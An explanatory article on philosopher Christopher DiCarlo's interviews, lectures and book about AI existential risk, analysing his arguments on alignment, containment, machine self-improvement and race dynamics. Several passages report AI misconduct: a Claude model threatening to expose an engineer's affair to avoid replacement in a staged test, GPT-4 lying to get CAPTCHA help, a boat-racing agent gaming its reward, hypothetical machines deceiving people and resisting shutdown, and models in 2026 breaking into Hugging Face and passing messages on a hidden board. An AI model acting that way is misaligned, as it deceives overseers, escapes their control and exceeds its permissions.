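# Christopher DiCarlo's media appearances on AI risk

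## Who DiCarlo is and where he has spoken about AI

Christopher DiCarlo is a Canadian philosopher, teacher and author who warns general audiences that artificial intelligence (AI) may soon outgrow human control. He lives in Guelph, Ontario, and has a doctorate in the philosophy of science and ethics from the University of Waterloo. According to *Christopher DiCarlo*, a directory profile on The Org, he has taught at the University of Toronto and at Ryerson University (now Toronto Metropolitan University) since 1998. His biographies differ on where in the University of Toronto he teaches. The bookseller Abbey's places him in the biology department at the Mississauga campus, while the Freethought Society's event listing, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity* (2025), places him in philosophy at Scarborough. He may have taught in both at different times.

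For most of his career, his public work was about critical thinking. His best-known book on the subject is *How to Become a Really Good Pain in the Ass* (2011), a guide to asking awkward questions well, and *So You Think You Can Think* followed in 2020. The broadcaster TV Ontario gave him its Best Lecturer in Ontario award, and he has been Canada's Humanist of the Year. In 2024 he told the interviewer Scott Douglas Jacobsen that he had meant to spend the rest of his days promoting critical thinking, until ChatGPT "nudged me back into doing AI". He said "back" because in the 1990s he had sought funding for an "inference machine", a computer that would find connections in information that people miss.

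DiCarlo was talking about AI in public shortly before ChatGPT came out. Matt Payne's *Will Artificial Intelligence bolster or destroy humanity?* (2022) describes an August 2022 episode of the Canadian show *Podcast for Inquiry*. DiCarlo and the host, Leslie Rosenblood, set out to discuss how to avoid a robot apocalypse, but found that they first had to address the harder question of what anyone would want a perfectly functioning AI to do.

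### Convergence Analysis and "Building a God"

DiCarlo is Senior Researcher and Ethicist at Convergence Analysis, a small non-profit think tank that David Kristoffersson and Justin Shovelain began in 2017 as a research collaboration. When it launched as an institute, it announced work on scenarios of how AI might develop, recommendations for governing it, and public awareness, which is DiCarlo's job. Biographies usually call the group UK-based, though it describes itself as a US non-profit in *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research*.

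The group's spending helps explain why he appeared on so many shows in 2025. Convergence Analysis' *Convergence 2024 Impact Review*, from March 2025, puts the 2024 budget at $950,000 for a team of nine. The money came from individual donors and from grant-makers worried about catastrophic risk, including the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The group spent about $40,000 on publicity for DiCarlo's book and planned a book tour across the US and Canada from May 2025. So the interviews were partly a campaign that an AI-safety organisation planned and paid for. There is also some overlap between the campaign and the group's policy research. In October 2024 Convergence and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed national registries of AI models, and DiCarlo regularly calls for a registry that would require developers to declare what they are building and how far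 they have got.

In March 2025, Convergence had funding only until June of that year. It evidently found more, or at least DiCarlo kept his title. *AI and the Future of Humanity with Dr. Christopher DiCarlo*, the announcement by the University of Louisville's McConnell Center of a lecture on 2 September 2026, still lists his post at Convergence in the present tense. This is good evidence but not quite proof, because speakers' biographies are sometimes out of date.

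Prometheus Books published DiCarlo's *Building a God: The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and the Race to Control It* in January 2025. DiCarlo argues that a few companies are racing to build a machine so much more intelligent than people that it would seem like a god, and that nobody yet knows how to make such a machine behave. Three chapters cover the history, benefits and harms of AI, and the other three teach critical thinking and ethics and suggest what readers can do.

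### The terms he uses

DiCarlo sorts AI into three levels. Artificial narrow intelligence (ANI) does only the task its makers built it for. His example for Jacobsen was a robot vacuum cleaner, which will never tell its owner that it would rather be an accountant. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI), which he calls godlike, is far beyond human ability in every field. He writes in the magazine *Humanist Perspectives* that ASI would be to us as we are to ants.

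DiCarlo does not strictly separate AGI from ASI. In the Jacobsen interview he describes AGI as "superior to humans in every way", which by the definitions above is ASI. This matters when he gives dates, because a forecast for AGI is not a forecast for ASI. ChatGPT is also hard to classify. It can write a sonnet, debug a program and plan a holiday, so it does not fit well in ANI with the vacuum cleaner, yet few people in 2025 would have called it AGI. In his lecture slides, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity*, DiCarlo puts Siri, Alexa and self-driving cars under ANI and lists ChatGPT separately, under practical applications of AI today.

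Alignment means making an AI system pursue what people value. Containment means limiting what the system can reach or affect, so that it does little harm even if it is misaligned. An AI with no internet connection and no control over machinery would be well contained whatever its aims, but DiCarlo worries that a system much cleverer than the people running it would find a way out. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, worldwide catastrophe, which excludes some other harms on his list, such as biased lending software and faked videos.

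### Interviews and talks, 2024 to 2026

Most of DiCarlo's documented interviews are connected with the book. The technology journalist Adario Strange interviewed him for the MARS Magazine Podcast episode *Is 2025 the year we build an AI god?*. In January 2025 he appeared on DataFramed, a podcast for people who work with data, which published a full transcript. His Good Question Podcast episode came out in March 2025. The Finding Genius Podcast also has an episode with him, but its notes are so similar to Good Question's that the two may be the same recording, so they count as one interview in the table.

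In April, the Boston public radio station WBUR ran *Ask the ethicist* (2025), by Willis Ryder Arnold and Deborah Becker. Two more podcast episodes are undated but treat the book as new, so both are probably from 2025. One is by the Montreal marketing writer Mitch Joel (*Christopher DiCarlo on AI Ethics and the Hope We Get It Right*). The other is by Andrew Keen, whose Keen On America introduces DiCarlo a little drily as one of many "self-styled ethicists". In September, DiCarlo spoke on Guelph Politicast, a podcast from his home town, in *The Devils Building a God* (2025), just before appearing at the nearby Eden Mills Writers' Festival.

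He gives talks to smaller audiences, many of them humanist. West Hill United's undated *Building a God* announces a talk at a Toronto congregation. Contact North's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity* (2025) was a webinar for an Ontario online-learning network. The Humanist Society of Santa Barbara's *The Secular Circular* (2025) advertises a Zoom lecture that the Freethought Society co-hosted that September.

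A dash in the table means the detail is unknown. The Louisville entry is based on an announcement that gives a weekday but no year; 2 September fell on a Wednesday in 2026.

| Date | Outlet or event | Host | Length | Audience | Transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Good Men Project, interview by Jacobsen | Scott Douglas Jacobsen | Text | General readers | Yes |
| Around New Year 2025 | MARS Magazine Podcast | Adario Strange | — | Technology and gaming fans | — |
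| January 2025 | DataFramed | DataCamp | — | People who work with data | Yes |
| 25 March 2025 | The Good Question Podcast | — | — | General, "AI-curious" | — |
| 25 April 2025 | WBUR, *Ask the ethicist* | Byline: Arnold and Becker | — | US public radio listeners | — |
| Probably 2025 | Six Pixels of Separation no. 978, Joel | Mitch Joel | 58:55 | Business and marketing | — |
| Probably 2025 | Keen On America | Andrew Keen | — | General | — |
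| 11 June 2025 | Contact North webinar | Contact North | — | Educators | Slides only |
| 3 September 2025 | Guelph Politicast | Guelph Politico | — | Local listeners | — |
| 7 September 2025 | Eden Mills Writers' Festival | The festival | — | Book readers | — |
| 20 September 2025 | Zoom lecture, Humanist Society of Santa Barbara | With the Freethought Society | About 90 minutes, then questions | Humanists and sceptics | An attendee's report |
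| 2 September 2026 | Lecture, McConnell Center, Louisville | McConnell Center | — | General public, free | — |
| — | Talk at West Hill United | The congregation | — | Churchgoers | — |

The list has no entry for 2023 and is weighted toward podcasts. Convergence also claims coverage in ten major outlets and educational platforms around the end of 2024, including Politico, Forbes and CBS, but in its review it identifies no article or broadcast from any of these three. The closest match is a mention of "early feature coverage from Forbes Books", a book imprint that carries the magazine's name.

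### The standing lecture

DiCarlo has one main talk, "AI and the Future of Humanity", which he gives repeatedly. The Contact North webinar, the September 2025 Zoom lecture and the 2026 Louisville lecture all had roughly that title. He has also taught two introductory courses on AI ethics with the Life Institute at Toronto Metropolitan University, which runs classes for older adults.

The surviving slides mention products from May 2025, so they date from that month or later. Robert Bernstein's *Building a God*, published on a local news site, describes the Santa Barbara lecture at length. DiCarlo opened by comparing AI to a tsunami on the horizon that doesn't look like much but is 100 feet tall and coming at 100 miles an hour.

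After a short history, from Alan Turing's 1950 test for machine thought to the Dartmouth summer workshop of 1956, he goes through ten benefits and then ten harms. The slides say openly that the benefits come from asking ChatGPT. They run from better diagnosis and personal tutoring to help for disabled people and new kinds of art. His most solid example in Santa Barbara was AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that works out the shapes of proteins. Before it, he said, scientists knew about 194,000 structures; now they have over 200 million. (Nearly all of the new ones are predictions, not laboratory measurements, which he seems not to have mentioned.)

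The list of harms starts with systems whose reasoning nobody can follow, then covers bias, loss of privacy, misalignment, dependency, unemployment, an arms race, loneliness, disinformation and, last, existential risk. DiCarlo has personal experience with some of this. Six months earlier, a caller using a faked version of his son's voice had told him about a traffic accident, and DiCarlo detected the fraud by asking for his son's middle name. He advises families to agree on a safe word.

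DiCarlo was much gloomier about jobs in his Santa Barbara talk than in his slides. In the slide on unemployment, he cites evidence that AI and other new technologies will create more jobs than they destroy. In the talk, by Bernstein's account, he said that one could at best hope for new jobs and that none were in sight, and he called for a plan such as a universal basic income. When a parent asked what a child should study, he recommended the trades and nursing. The talk is probably closer to what he thinks, since the slide reads like a stock paragraph.

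Two of his reported claims that day were overstated. Bernstein reports him saying that AI already used more power than all of Japan. The International Energy Agency had forecast that spring that the world's data centres would use more electricity than Japan by 2030, so either DiCarlo or Bernstein seems to have turned a forecast into a fact. DiCarlo also said that Claude 4 Opus, a model from Anthropic, had concealed its intentions to avoid shutdown, and that this had happened with every large language model. In the best-known case, the model threatened to expose an engineer's affair during a test that Anthropic's researchers had staged to see how it would respond to the threat of replacement. They later saw similar behaviour in many rival models in similar tests, so "every" is somewhat overstated.

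In the last part, he tells people to read about AI, join a concerned group, boycott companies they object to, talk to politicians and vote strategically. He then uses three slides to make the same argument about climate change, hunger and war, that we can solve the problem if we get AI right, but AI may destroy us all if we don't. This is effective rhetoric, but it leaves out the wide range of outcomes in which AI does some good and some damage without causing extinction. Most of his own twenty items fall within that range.

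The audience in Santa Barbara mostly asked for advice, but one listener questioned the central assumption by asking whether a superintelligence might turn out to be cooperative. DiCarlo answered that nobody has any idea, and added that such a machine would have access to anything people say aloud about controlling it. A reader who commented under Bernstein's article accepted that there were serious dangers, but put threats to human survival "more in the fear/anger-mongering category".

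### Articles and his own podcast

DiCarlo has written less about AI than he has spoken about it. *Humanist Perspectives* lists two of his articles on the subject, "AI 101 and the Future of Humanity" and "Artificial Intelligence and Humanism in Action", and a piece on misinformation. Big Think has an author page for him, which suggests that he has also written for that site.

He also hosts *All Thinks Considered*, a series of long conversations about critical thinking and public questions. Convergence launched it under its awareness programme in January 2024, initially releasing episodes every two weeks, and it had reached 23 episodes by March 2025. Guests have included the philosopher Peter Singer, the psychologist Steven Pinker, the conspiracy theory investigator Mick West, and Kelly Carlin, daughter of the comedian George Carlin. DiCarlo told Jacobsen that the second season deals entirely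 with AI.

The two AI specialists Convergence names are Robert Trager, who works on the international governance of AI, and Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist known for arguing that very different AI systems would tend to develop the same drives, such as self-preservation. When explaining to Jacobsen how AI might improve itself, DiCarlo credits Omohundro with the idea that there could be millions of AGIs, rather than just one, all improving themselves at once. DiCarlo also had Keanu Reeves, the star of *The Matrix*, in mind as a guest and was trying to get him as a spokesperson for AI safety.

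## The 2024 interview with Scott Douglas Jacobsen

Judging from DiCarlo's remarks, his interview with Jacobsen took place in 2024, probably in the spring or early summer. He predicts that a Trump government, if elected in November, would "open up the floodgates on AI". He also gives January 2025 as his book's publication date and plans to have a guest back on his podcast in August. He was therefore making his case before most of the book's publicity. Jacobsen mostly lets him talk, but asks a few good questions that DiCarlo only half answers.

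### The machine he could not fund

DiCarlo compares the inference machine he proposed in the 1990s to telescopes and microscopes. We build those to see things that are far away or small, he tells Jacobsen, so why not build "big brains" to think with? According to Payne's notes to the 2022 podcast, DiCarlo named the plan the OSTOK Project, short for Onion Skin Theory of Knowledge.

Looking for missed connections between papers was a sensible idea, as an example from the 1980s shows. Don Swanson, an American information scientist, noticed that some medical papers linked Raynaud's disease, a circulation problem in the fingers and toes, to thick blood. Other papers showed that fish oil thins the blood, but the two groups hardly cited each other. Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a later trial gave him some support. DiCarlo wanted a machine to find such connections in research on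 cancer, Alzheimer's disease and climate change. By Bernstein's account of the 2025 lecture, he also meant it to help legislators, and he pitched it to academics and politicians as a way to win Canada recognition. Everyone said it was a good idea, but nobody funded it.

DiCarlo says that ChatGPT brought him back to the subject because a machine he had thought was at least 40 years away now looked about four years away. (In the 2025 lecture he remembered the old estimate as 100 years.) But he was already interested three months before ChatGPT's release, when he discussed OSTOK on the 2022 podcast as a way for AI to help humanity. ChatGPT seems to have changed his mind about how much time was left.

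DiCarlo used the telescope argument again in *Artificial Intelligence and Humanism in Action*, his 2025 essay for *Humanist Perspectives*. In a footnote, he says he had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite the half about AI in a mixture of his own style, Carl Sagan's and Christopher Hitchens's, so the essay is a better guide to his opinions than to his phrasing.

### Putting morals into a god

"The old story used to be top-down," DiCarlo tells Jacobsen. In that story, the gods already existed and gave people rules. Now people are making the god and have to decide what rules to give it. This reversal is the most useful part of the metaphor. Believers who disliked a commandment could suppose that God knew better than they did, but nobody can suppose that about a software company that writes rules for an AI.

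DiCarlo himself suggests the golden rule, reasoning that the machine wouldn't want to be harmed, so it shouldn't harm others. This is one of the weaker parts of the interview. The golden rule works fairly well between people because much the same things hurt all of us, but a machine with a thousand backup copies might not mind losing one, and might conclude that we shouldn't mind either. DiCarlo also expects a superintelligence to have little to fear from us, so it wouldn't have the other usual reason to reciprocate, which is to avoid retaliation. He mentions utilitarianism, the objection that people have rights that nobody may trade away for the general good, and virtue ethics, but he doesn't choose between them. His book is supposed to help readers choose for themselves, which is reasonable for a textbook, but a developer has to choose something.

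The metaphor also leads people to imagine a single machine. DiCarlo considers an alternative he calls "AGI angels", systems that are each brilliant at one job. His example is a system that plans a trip to California and can do nothing else. (The transcript has "triptych", but he probably said TripTik, the route planner that North American motoring clubs offer.) Such a system would never try to take over the world. But by DiCarlo's own definitions it would be narrow AI, however good it was. He also doubts that the angels would stay separate, because customers would want one system that does everything. General-purpose chatbots were already developing in that direction in 2024.

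### Align, control or contain

DiCarlo first asks whether we can align such a machine so that it cooperates with human values. If we can't, he asks whether we can control it by boxing it in so that it can't get out and outsiders can't hack it. If control fails, he asks whether we can at least contain it once it is loose. Most people in the field would count boxing as containment, so the distinction between his last two questions isn't clear.

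A more serious problem is that the safeguards could all fail for the same reason. Suppose each of the three has a one-in-ten chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is one in a thousand. But if a single cause, such as the machine being much cleverer than the people running it, defeats all of them, the chance is one in ten. DiCarlo seems to expect a shared cause, since he says that by the time anyone thinks of turning the machine off, it will have worked out how to outmanoeuvre them. His fallbacks are therefore most useful while the systems are still weaker than the people running them.

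The interview includes one idea for using that early period, which is to have today's AI help write the ethical rules for its successors. The idea appears in the middle of DiCarlo's answer, but it reads like a question from Jacobsen that was merged into the answer in the transcript. DiCarlo credits the idea to Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, and says only that "we hope" it will be possible.

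He uses two stories to explain why alignment is hard. The first is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI whose only purpose is to make paperclips. Everyone is pleased with the paperclips until the raw materials run out and the AI notices that human bodies contain matter it could use. It doesn't hate people, but its goal counts only paperclips, so it would always trade a human life for one more. DiCarlo adds that the machine might deceive people before killing them.

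The second story comes from the cartoon *Rick and Morty*. Rick leaves his granddaughter Summer in his spaceship and tells the ship to keep her safe. When a stranger bangs on the ship, it kills him. Summer tells it not to do that again, so it paralyses the next man. (In the episode, when she forbids that too, the ship moves on to psychological torture.) This story is the more instructive of the two because Summer corrects the fault, as a sensible engineer would, but each correction rules out only one method and leaves the ship free to use the next worst.

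One objection is that modern language models understand instructions much better than this. If you asked one to keep a girl safe, it would know that you didn't want passers-by paralysed. But knowing what people want is different from acting on it. Bostrom's machine, in DiCarlo's telling, must know what people want in order to deceive them. Real software has also, on a small scale, done exactly what its makers rewarded. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. It learned to circle and hit the same targets, caught fire repeatedly, never finished the race and scored more than human players did.

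The other route to disaster DiCarlo describes is a machine that becomes conscious and refuses to let us turn it off. But a machine could resist being turned off without being conscious. One built to make paperclips would have a reason to, since it can't make any while it's off.

### Techno-selection

In the interview, DiCarlo uses the term "techno-selection" for machines directing their own evolution. In natural selection, the environment determines which plants and animals survive and breed. In artificial selection, people choose which ones breed, which is how they turned grey wolves into pugs. In techno-selection, machines would choose how to improve the next generation of machines.

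He calls this Lamarckian, after Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, the French naturalist who thought that animals pass on traits they acquire during their lives. In his theory, a giraffe that stretches for high leaves will have calves with longer necks. In Darwin's, giraffes that happen to be born with longer necks eat better and leave more young, so necks lengthen over many generations. An AI could work out what its successor needed and build it in, without waiting for chance variations. It could also pass on what it had learned directly, as developers already do when they train one model on another's answers.

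DiCarlo developed the idea with two colleagues at Convergence, Justin Bullock and Elliot McKernon, in *Machine Evolution*, a post on an online forum. Humanist Perspectives has a fuller version for general readers, also titled *Machine Evolution*. Both versions accept that human manufacturers already work in a Lamarckian way, deliberately keeping what works and improving on it, so Lamarck's principle doesn't distinguish techno-selection from ordinary engineering. The difference is that machines, rather than people, would do the engineering. Both versions also say that this could happen with or without machine consciousness, which is more careful than what DiCarlo tells Jacobsen.

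A reader of the forum post objected that evolution works by "trying lots of dumb stuff", while AI researchers proceed very deliberately. One of the post's authors agreed that the comparison was pretty inexact. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical paper, similarly argues that as long as people do the selecting, they can select for obedience and docility, as breeders did with dogs, and that even ruthless competition between companies need not produce selfish machines. But it also accepts that superintelligent AIs reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger, which is roughly DiCarlo's point. The subject has become more respectable since he took it up. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) describes a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on "evolvable AI", which might bring about one of the major transitions in evolution, of which there have been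 only seven or eight in nearly four billion years.

Techno-selection is frightening mainly if it happens fast. DiCarlo calls it "immediate" and uses the word "foom" for a jump to superintelligence too quick for anyone to stop. He borrows the word from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects superintelligence to kill everyone. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, disputes this view in an episode of the podcast Into AI Safety, *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, and in a journal article, *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He argues that good ideas become harder to find. For example, keeping up the regular doubling of chip density came to need about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. He also argues that the slowest step in a process, such as building hardware, limits the speed of the whole process.

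Whether there is a "foom" depends largely on whether the gains from each round of self-improvement shrink. Suppose the first round raises an AI's ability by 10 points, and each later round adds 80% as much as the one before. The gains are then 10, 8, 6.4 and so on, and their total never exceeds 50, however many rounds there are. If each round instead adds more than the last, the total has no limit.

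DiCarlo could cite better evidence now than he could in 2024. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which Gemini, Google's language model, proposes computer programs and automatic tests pick out the best. It sped up a calculation used to train Gemini, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. *AI 2027* (April 2025), a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, goes much further and describes AI taking over AI research during 2027, but it is a forecast, not evidence. None of this refutes Thorstad, because research can speed up for a while and then level off. But it is now hard to deny that AI helps to improve AI, so the argument is mostly about how far that improvement will go.

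### Four years, 5 to 20%, and 400 people

DiCarlo gives Jacobsen several figures without sources. His estimate of four years to AGI points to 2028. In his Humanist Perspectives essay, he credits Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with predicting AGI by 2028, so Altman may also be the source of the earlier figure. DiCarlo adds that other people say 2 to 10 years, but that range leaves out the forecasts of many researchers. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (January 2024). The combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047.

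That makes DiCarlo look like an outlier, but forecasts were moving closer to his. A similar survey only a year earlier had given 2060. According to Bernstein's account of the 2025 lecture, DiCarlo said that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had in two years cut his estimate for AGI from 10–20 years away to about 2–5.

The survey by Grace and colleagues is also a likely source for his 5–20% chance of harm to humankind. They asked about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answers were 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question, and the averages ran from about 14% to 19%. Elon Musk, whom DiCarlo mentions, put the risk at 10 or 20% in March 2024. If "harm" means something close to extinction, the range is a fair summary of published opinion. If it includes any serious harm, such as a long power cut across a continent, 5% is probably too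 low.

DiCarlo is less fair about who holds which opinion. He says that people with no worries, such as the investor Marc Andreessen, are in the minority, and he contrasts them with "doomsayers" such as Hinton and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. But about two-thirds of the researchers in the survey thought superhuman AI was more likely to have good outcomes than bad ones, and many of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance of extremely bad ones. DiCarlo's own position is closer to that of these optimists than his language suggests. Bernstein reports that in the 2025 lecture, DiCarlo was glad that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares were making their case for near-certain doom, but didn't think things were quite so dire.

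The figure of 400 people almost certainly comes from 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, which estimated in 2022 that about 400 people worldwide were working directly on reducing existential risk from AI, with a range of 200 to 1,000. About three-quarters of them did technical research. DiCarlo describes the 400 as people "trying to raise awareness", but that was the job of only a few. The number was already old when he used it. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* puts the total at about 1,100.

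### Even 5%

DiCarlo's main argument for acting is that even a 5% chance of disaster is worth taking seriously. If the disaster is extinction, a 5% chance of it means 400 million expected deaths in a world of 8 billion people. Cutting the risk to 4% would save 80 million lives in expectation, more than the number of people who die worldwide each year.

The argument holds even if the numbers change considerably. If the real risk is a hundred times smaller, at 0.05%, the expected death toll is 4 million, and the same one-fifth reduction saves 800,000 lives. If slowing AI down for a year delayed medical advances that would have prevented a tenth of the world's roughly 60 million annual deaths, 6 million more people would die. The delay would still be worth it if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points.

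Someone has to show that a precaution would reduce the risk from 5% to 4%. The 5% comes from asking people's opinions, and there are no past superintelligences to check it against. The reduction to 4% is even more speculative. A precaution might do nothing, or it might slow only the careful companies and leave the careless ones ahead. If that raised the risk to 6%, the expected number of deaths would rise by 80 million.

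Thorstad also complains, in the Into AI Safety episode, that arguments like this have diverted hundreds of millions of dollars from proven ways of helping people. At about $5,000 per life saved, a typical figure for the best health charities, $100 million saves 20,000 people. The same money spent on AI safety would match that if it lowered the risk of extinction by only 0.00025 percentage points. DiCarlo could say that this is a very low bar. Thorstad could answer that nobody can measure whether a project has met it, while the charities can count the people they save. I think the disagreement lasts because both would be right.

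DiCarlo says "nobody knows" seven times in the interview. This is consistent with quoting odds, since a probability expresses uncertainty. A forecaster who gives a 20% chance of rain doesn't know whether it will rain. But DiCarlo also says "nobody has any idea". If that were true, 5% would be no better supported than 0.5% or 50%, and the argument from "even 5%" would have no basis.

He also applies the phrase selectively. He says nobody knows whether the machine will obey, but he is sure that its arrival is "a when not an if". He describes one camp that expects AGI to come from more computing power and data, another that thinks AI needs a body, and a third that would link many separate systems that learn from one another. He says nobody knows which will succeed. His four-year estimate should therefore be uncertain too, because it depends on one of these approaches working soon.

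### What Jacobsen asked

Jacobsen asked which of the 400 people were "less speculative and more empirically supportive". DiCarlo didn't name anyone, but said that Convergence had three teams looking for evidence and that the subject was "speculative up to a point". He then quoted the writer and podcaster Sam Harris's argument that AGI is inevitable. Later he described one team's scenario modelling as "the empirical stuff". Scenario modelling is useful for planning, but it isn't evidence that the imagined harms will happen.

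DiCarlo could have given a better answer even in 2024. In the Humanist Perspectives essay, he mentions that GPT-4 lied to a human worker to get help with a CAPTCHA, an online puzzle for proving that you aren't a robot. OpenAI had published that case in March 2023. It doesn't prove very much, because it came from a safety test with people guiding the model, but it's the kind of thing Jacobsen was asking for.

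Jacobsen also asked how critical thinking applies to fear-mongering about AI and to "the mythologizing of AI", and pointed out that "God" is a metaphor. DiCarlo replied by summarizing his book, including his ABC of critical thinking (arguments, biases and context). He didn't address whether calling a computer a god might mythologize AI.

Jacobsen's most searching question was about the word "general". He asked whether it leads people to measure machines against human intelligence, which psychologists divide up in different ways. DiCarlo called this a good question, said that his book defines intelligence, and then discussed the robot vacuum cleaner and AI's victories at chess, *Jeopardy!* and Go. But separate programs won those games, and the chess program couldn't have answered a quiz question. The victories are examples of narrow AI improving and don't explain what would make an AI general.

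The forecasts depend heavily on the definition. Grace and colleagues asked two questions that sound almost the same, but the date by which the chance reached 50% was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for machines being able to take over every occupation.

DiCarlo had already published a better reply in *Machine Evolution*, where he and his co-authors ask why a machine's consciousness should be like ours and point out that aeroplanes fly faster and higher than birds without flapping their wings. The same goes for intelligence. A machine could be very useful or very dangerous and still be worse than people at many things, so the date when it matches us at everything may matter less than DiCarlo's countdown suggests.

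## The January 2025 DataFramed interview

Richie Cotton, the host of DataFramed, opened the episode of 20 January 2025 by asking DiCarlo what the worst outcome of AI could be. "We all die," DiCarlo answered. They then discussed how that could happen, why companies won't slow down to prevent it, and what governments should do. Cotton's listeners work with data, and his questions were more practical than Jacobsen's.

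### Computers that stay where they are

DiCarlo argues that a computer can do great damage without moving, and he doesn't expect robots to rise up against us. He therefore prefers the film *Demon Seed* (1977) to *The Terminator* (1984). In *Demon Seed*, a computer called Proteus takes over its inventor's automated house and imprisons his wife there. The films are less different than this suggests, because Proteus soon acquires a mechanical arm, and in *The Terminator* the defence computer Skynet kills most of humanity with nuclear missiles before it builds its robots.

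He is right that a machine doesn't need legs to be dangerous. Software can move money, break into other computers and pay people to run errands. But great damage falls short of "we all die". A computer needs electricity, and people run the power stations and replace the parts. If it killed everyone next week, it would stop working soon afterwards. To survive our extinction, it would first need robots that could do this work, even if it didn't need them to kill us.

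### "It's for the historians"

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which later helped fund Convergence, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training any AI more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed it, including DiCarlo, who told Cotton he never expected a pause. "It's for the historians," he said. He wanted a record that some people had objected.

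No major company paused. Elon Musk signed the letter and had his own AI company, xAI, by that summer. But the letter may have done more than DiCarlo expected, because it made slowing down a respectable thing to propose. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. These signatories build the systems themselves, but they asked for less than the 2023 signatories did. They want the means to slow down and don't ask anyone to do so yet.

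### Present harms and extinction

DiCarlo accepts that AI already does harm, for example through bias and disinformation, but he puts these harms second to existential ones. His reason is that extinction is irreversible, whereas people can repair an unfair lending system and compensate its victims.

Four researchers known for criticizing large language models, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, answered the pause letter within days. They argued that the harms come from what companies do now, such as exploiting workers and taking people's data, and that talk of powerful future minds distracts from the people responsible. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is a good example of what they had in mind. The Dutch tax authority used software that scored claims for fraud risk and counted foreign nationality as a risk factor. The authority wrongly accused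 more than 20,000 families, some of whom lost their homes, and the government resigned over the affair in 2021.

Their case holds even if extinction is possible. We can see and measure present harms and check whether a remedy has worked, which nobody can do for superintelligence. Working on them is also practice, because a government that can't make a tax office explain its software is unlikely to control a machine that can outwit its officials.

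DiCarlo could reply that existential risk and present harms need not compete for attention. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) reports survey experiments with about 10,800 people in the US and Britain. Participants who read about existential risk worried more about it but no less about present harms, which still concerned them more. This is good evidence about the public but weaker evidence about legislators, who have time for only a few bills a year. They may have to choose between the two causes, because DiCarlo's favourite remedy, a registry of the most advanced AI models, would never have listed the Dutch software, which was quite simple.

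### The race

DiCarlo expects no pause because, he says, the first company to reach AGI will win so much that none will be willing to slow down. To illustrate, suppose two companies are competing for a prize worth 100. At equal speeds, each has an even chance of winning. If only one races, it wins nine times out of ten. The chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing is 5% if both go slowly, 15% if one races and 20% if both do. The table gives the first company's average winnings.

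| | Rival goes slowly | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| First company goes slowly | 47.5 | 8.5 |
| First company races | 76.5 | 40 |

Each company does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race even if neither is reckless or stupid. Each gets 40, but would have got 47.5 if both had gone slowly.

The result depends on how much a lead is worth, though. If a company that races alone wins only 55% of the time, racing against a slow rival brings 46.75 and going slowly brings 47.5, so a company that trusts its rival to hold back does best to hold back too. Against a racing rival, racing is still slightly better, at 40 to 38.25. The main problem is then trust rather than greed, and inspectors can help with that. DiCarlo assumes that the winner takes nearly everything. That might be true if AI began to improve itself very quickly, because a lead of a few months could then become permanent,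 but so far leads have been small and brief.

*Pacing the Frontier* also says that every company and country has strong competitive reasons not to slow down alone. An article from Fudan University in Shanghai describes a proposal to address this with a conditional pause, in which laboratories in several countries would stop together, and only if each could verify that the others had stopped.

DiCarlo is less reliable on the companies' history. OpenAI's founders in December 2015 included Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. Dario Amodei joined in 2016, then left with several colleagues and in 2021 founded Anthropic, which he now heads. DiCarlo also says that Anthropic released its model Claude, withdrew it and released it again. In fact, as Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations, the company delayed the first version's release by roughly six months because it wasn't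 sure how safe the model was.

The correct history would have supported DiCarlo's argument better. OpenAI's founders wanted a safer alternative to Google, and Anthropic's wanted a safer alternative to OpenAI, so two attempts to make AI safer each added a competitor to the race. While Anthropic delayed releasing Claude, OpenAI released ChatGPT and became a household name.

### Pinker's warning shot

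DiCarlo told Cotton about a suggestion from Steven Pinker, a psychologist who had been a guest on DiCarlo's podcast. Pinker thought that a "shot across the bow", an AI accident bad enough to frighten people but not to destroy them, might alert everyone to the danger. DiCarlo would rather have rules in place before any such accident than count on one that is only bad enough to serve as a warning.

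Something like Pinker's shot came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. According to *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, nobody had discovered until then that models in training had been able to use what amounted to a shared message board for months. He reports that many people became far more alarmed.

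Their alarm led Anthropic to make temporary changes to its pace, which Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, described to Fortune (2026) as a good first step. But he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of companies deciding case by case. Then, on a Saturday in September, the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of each other, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

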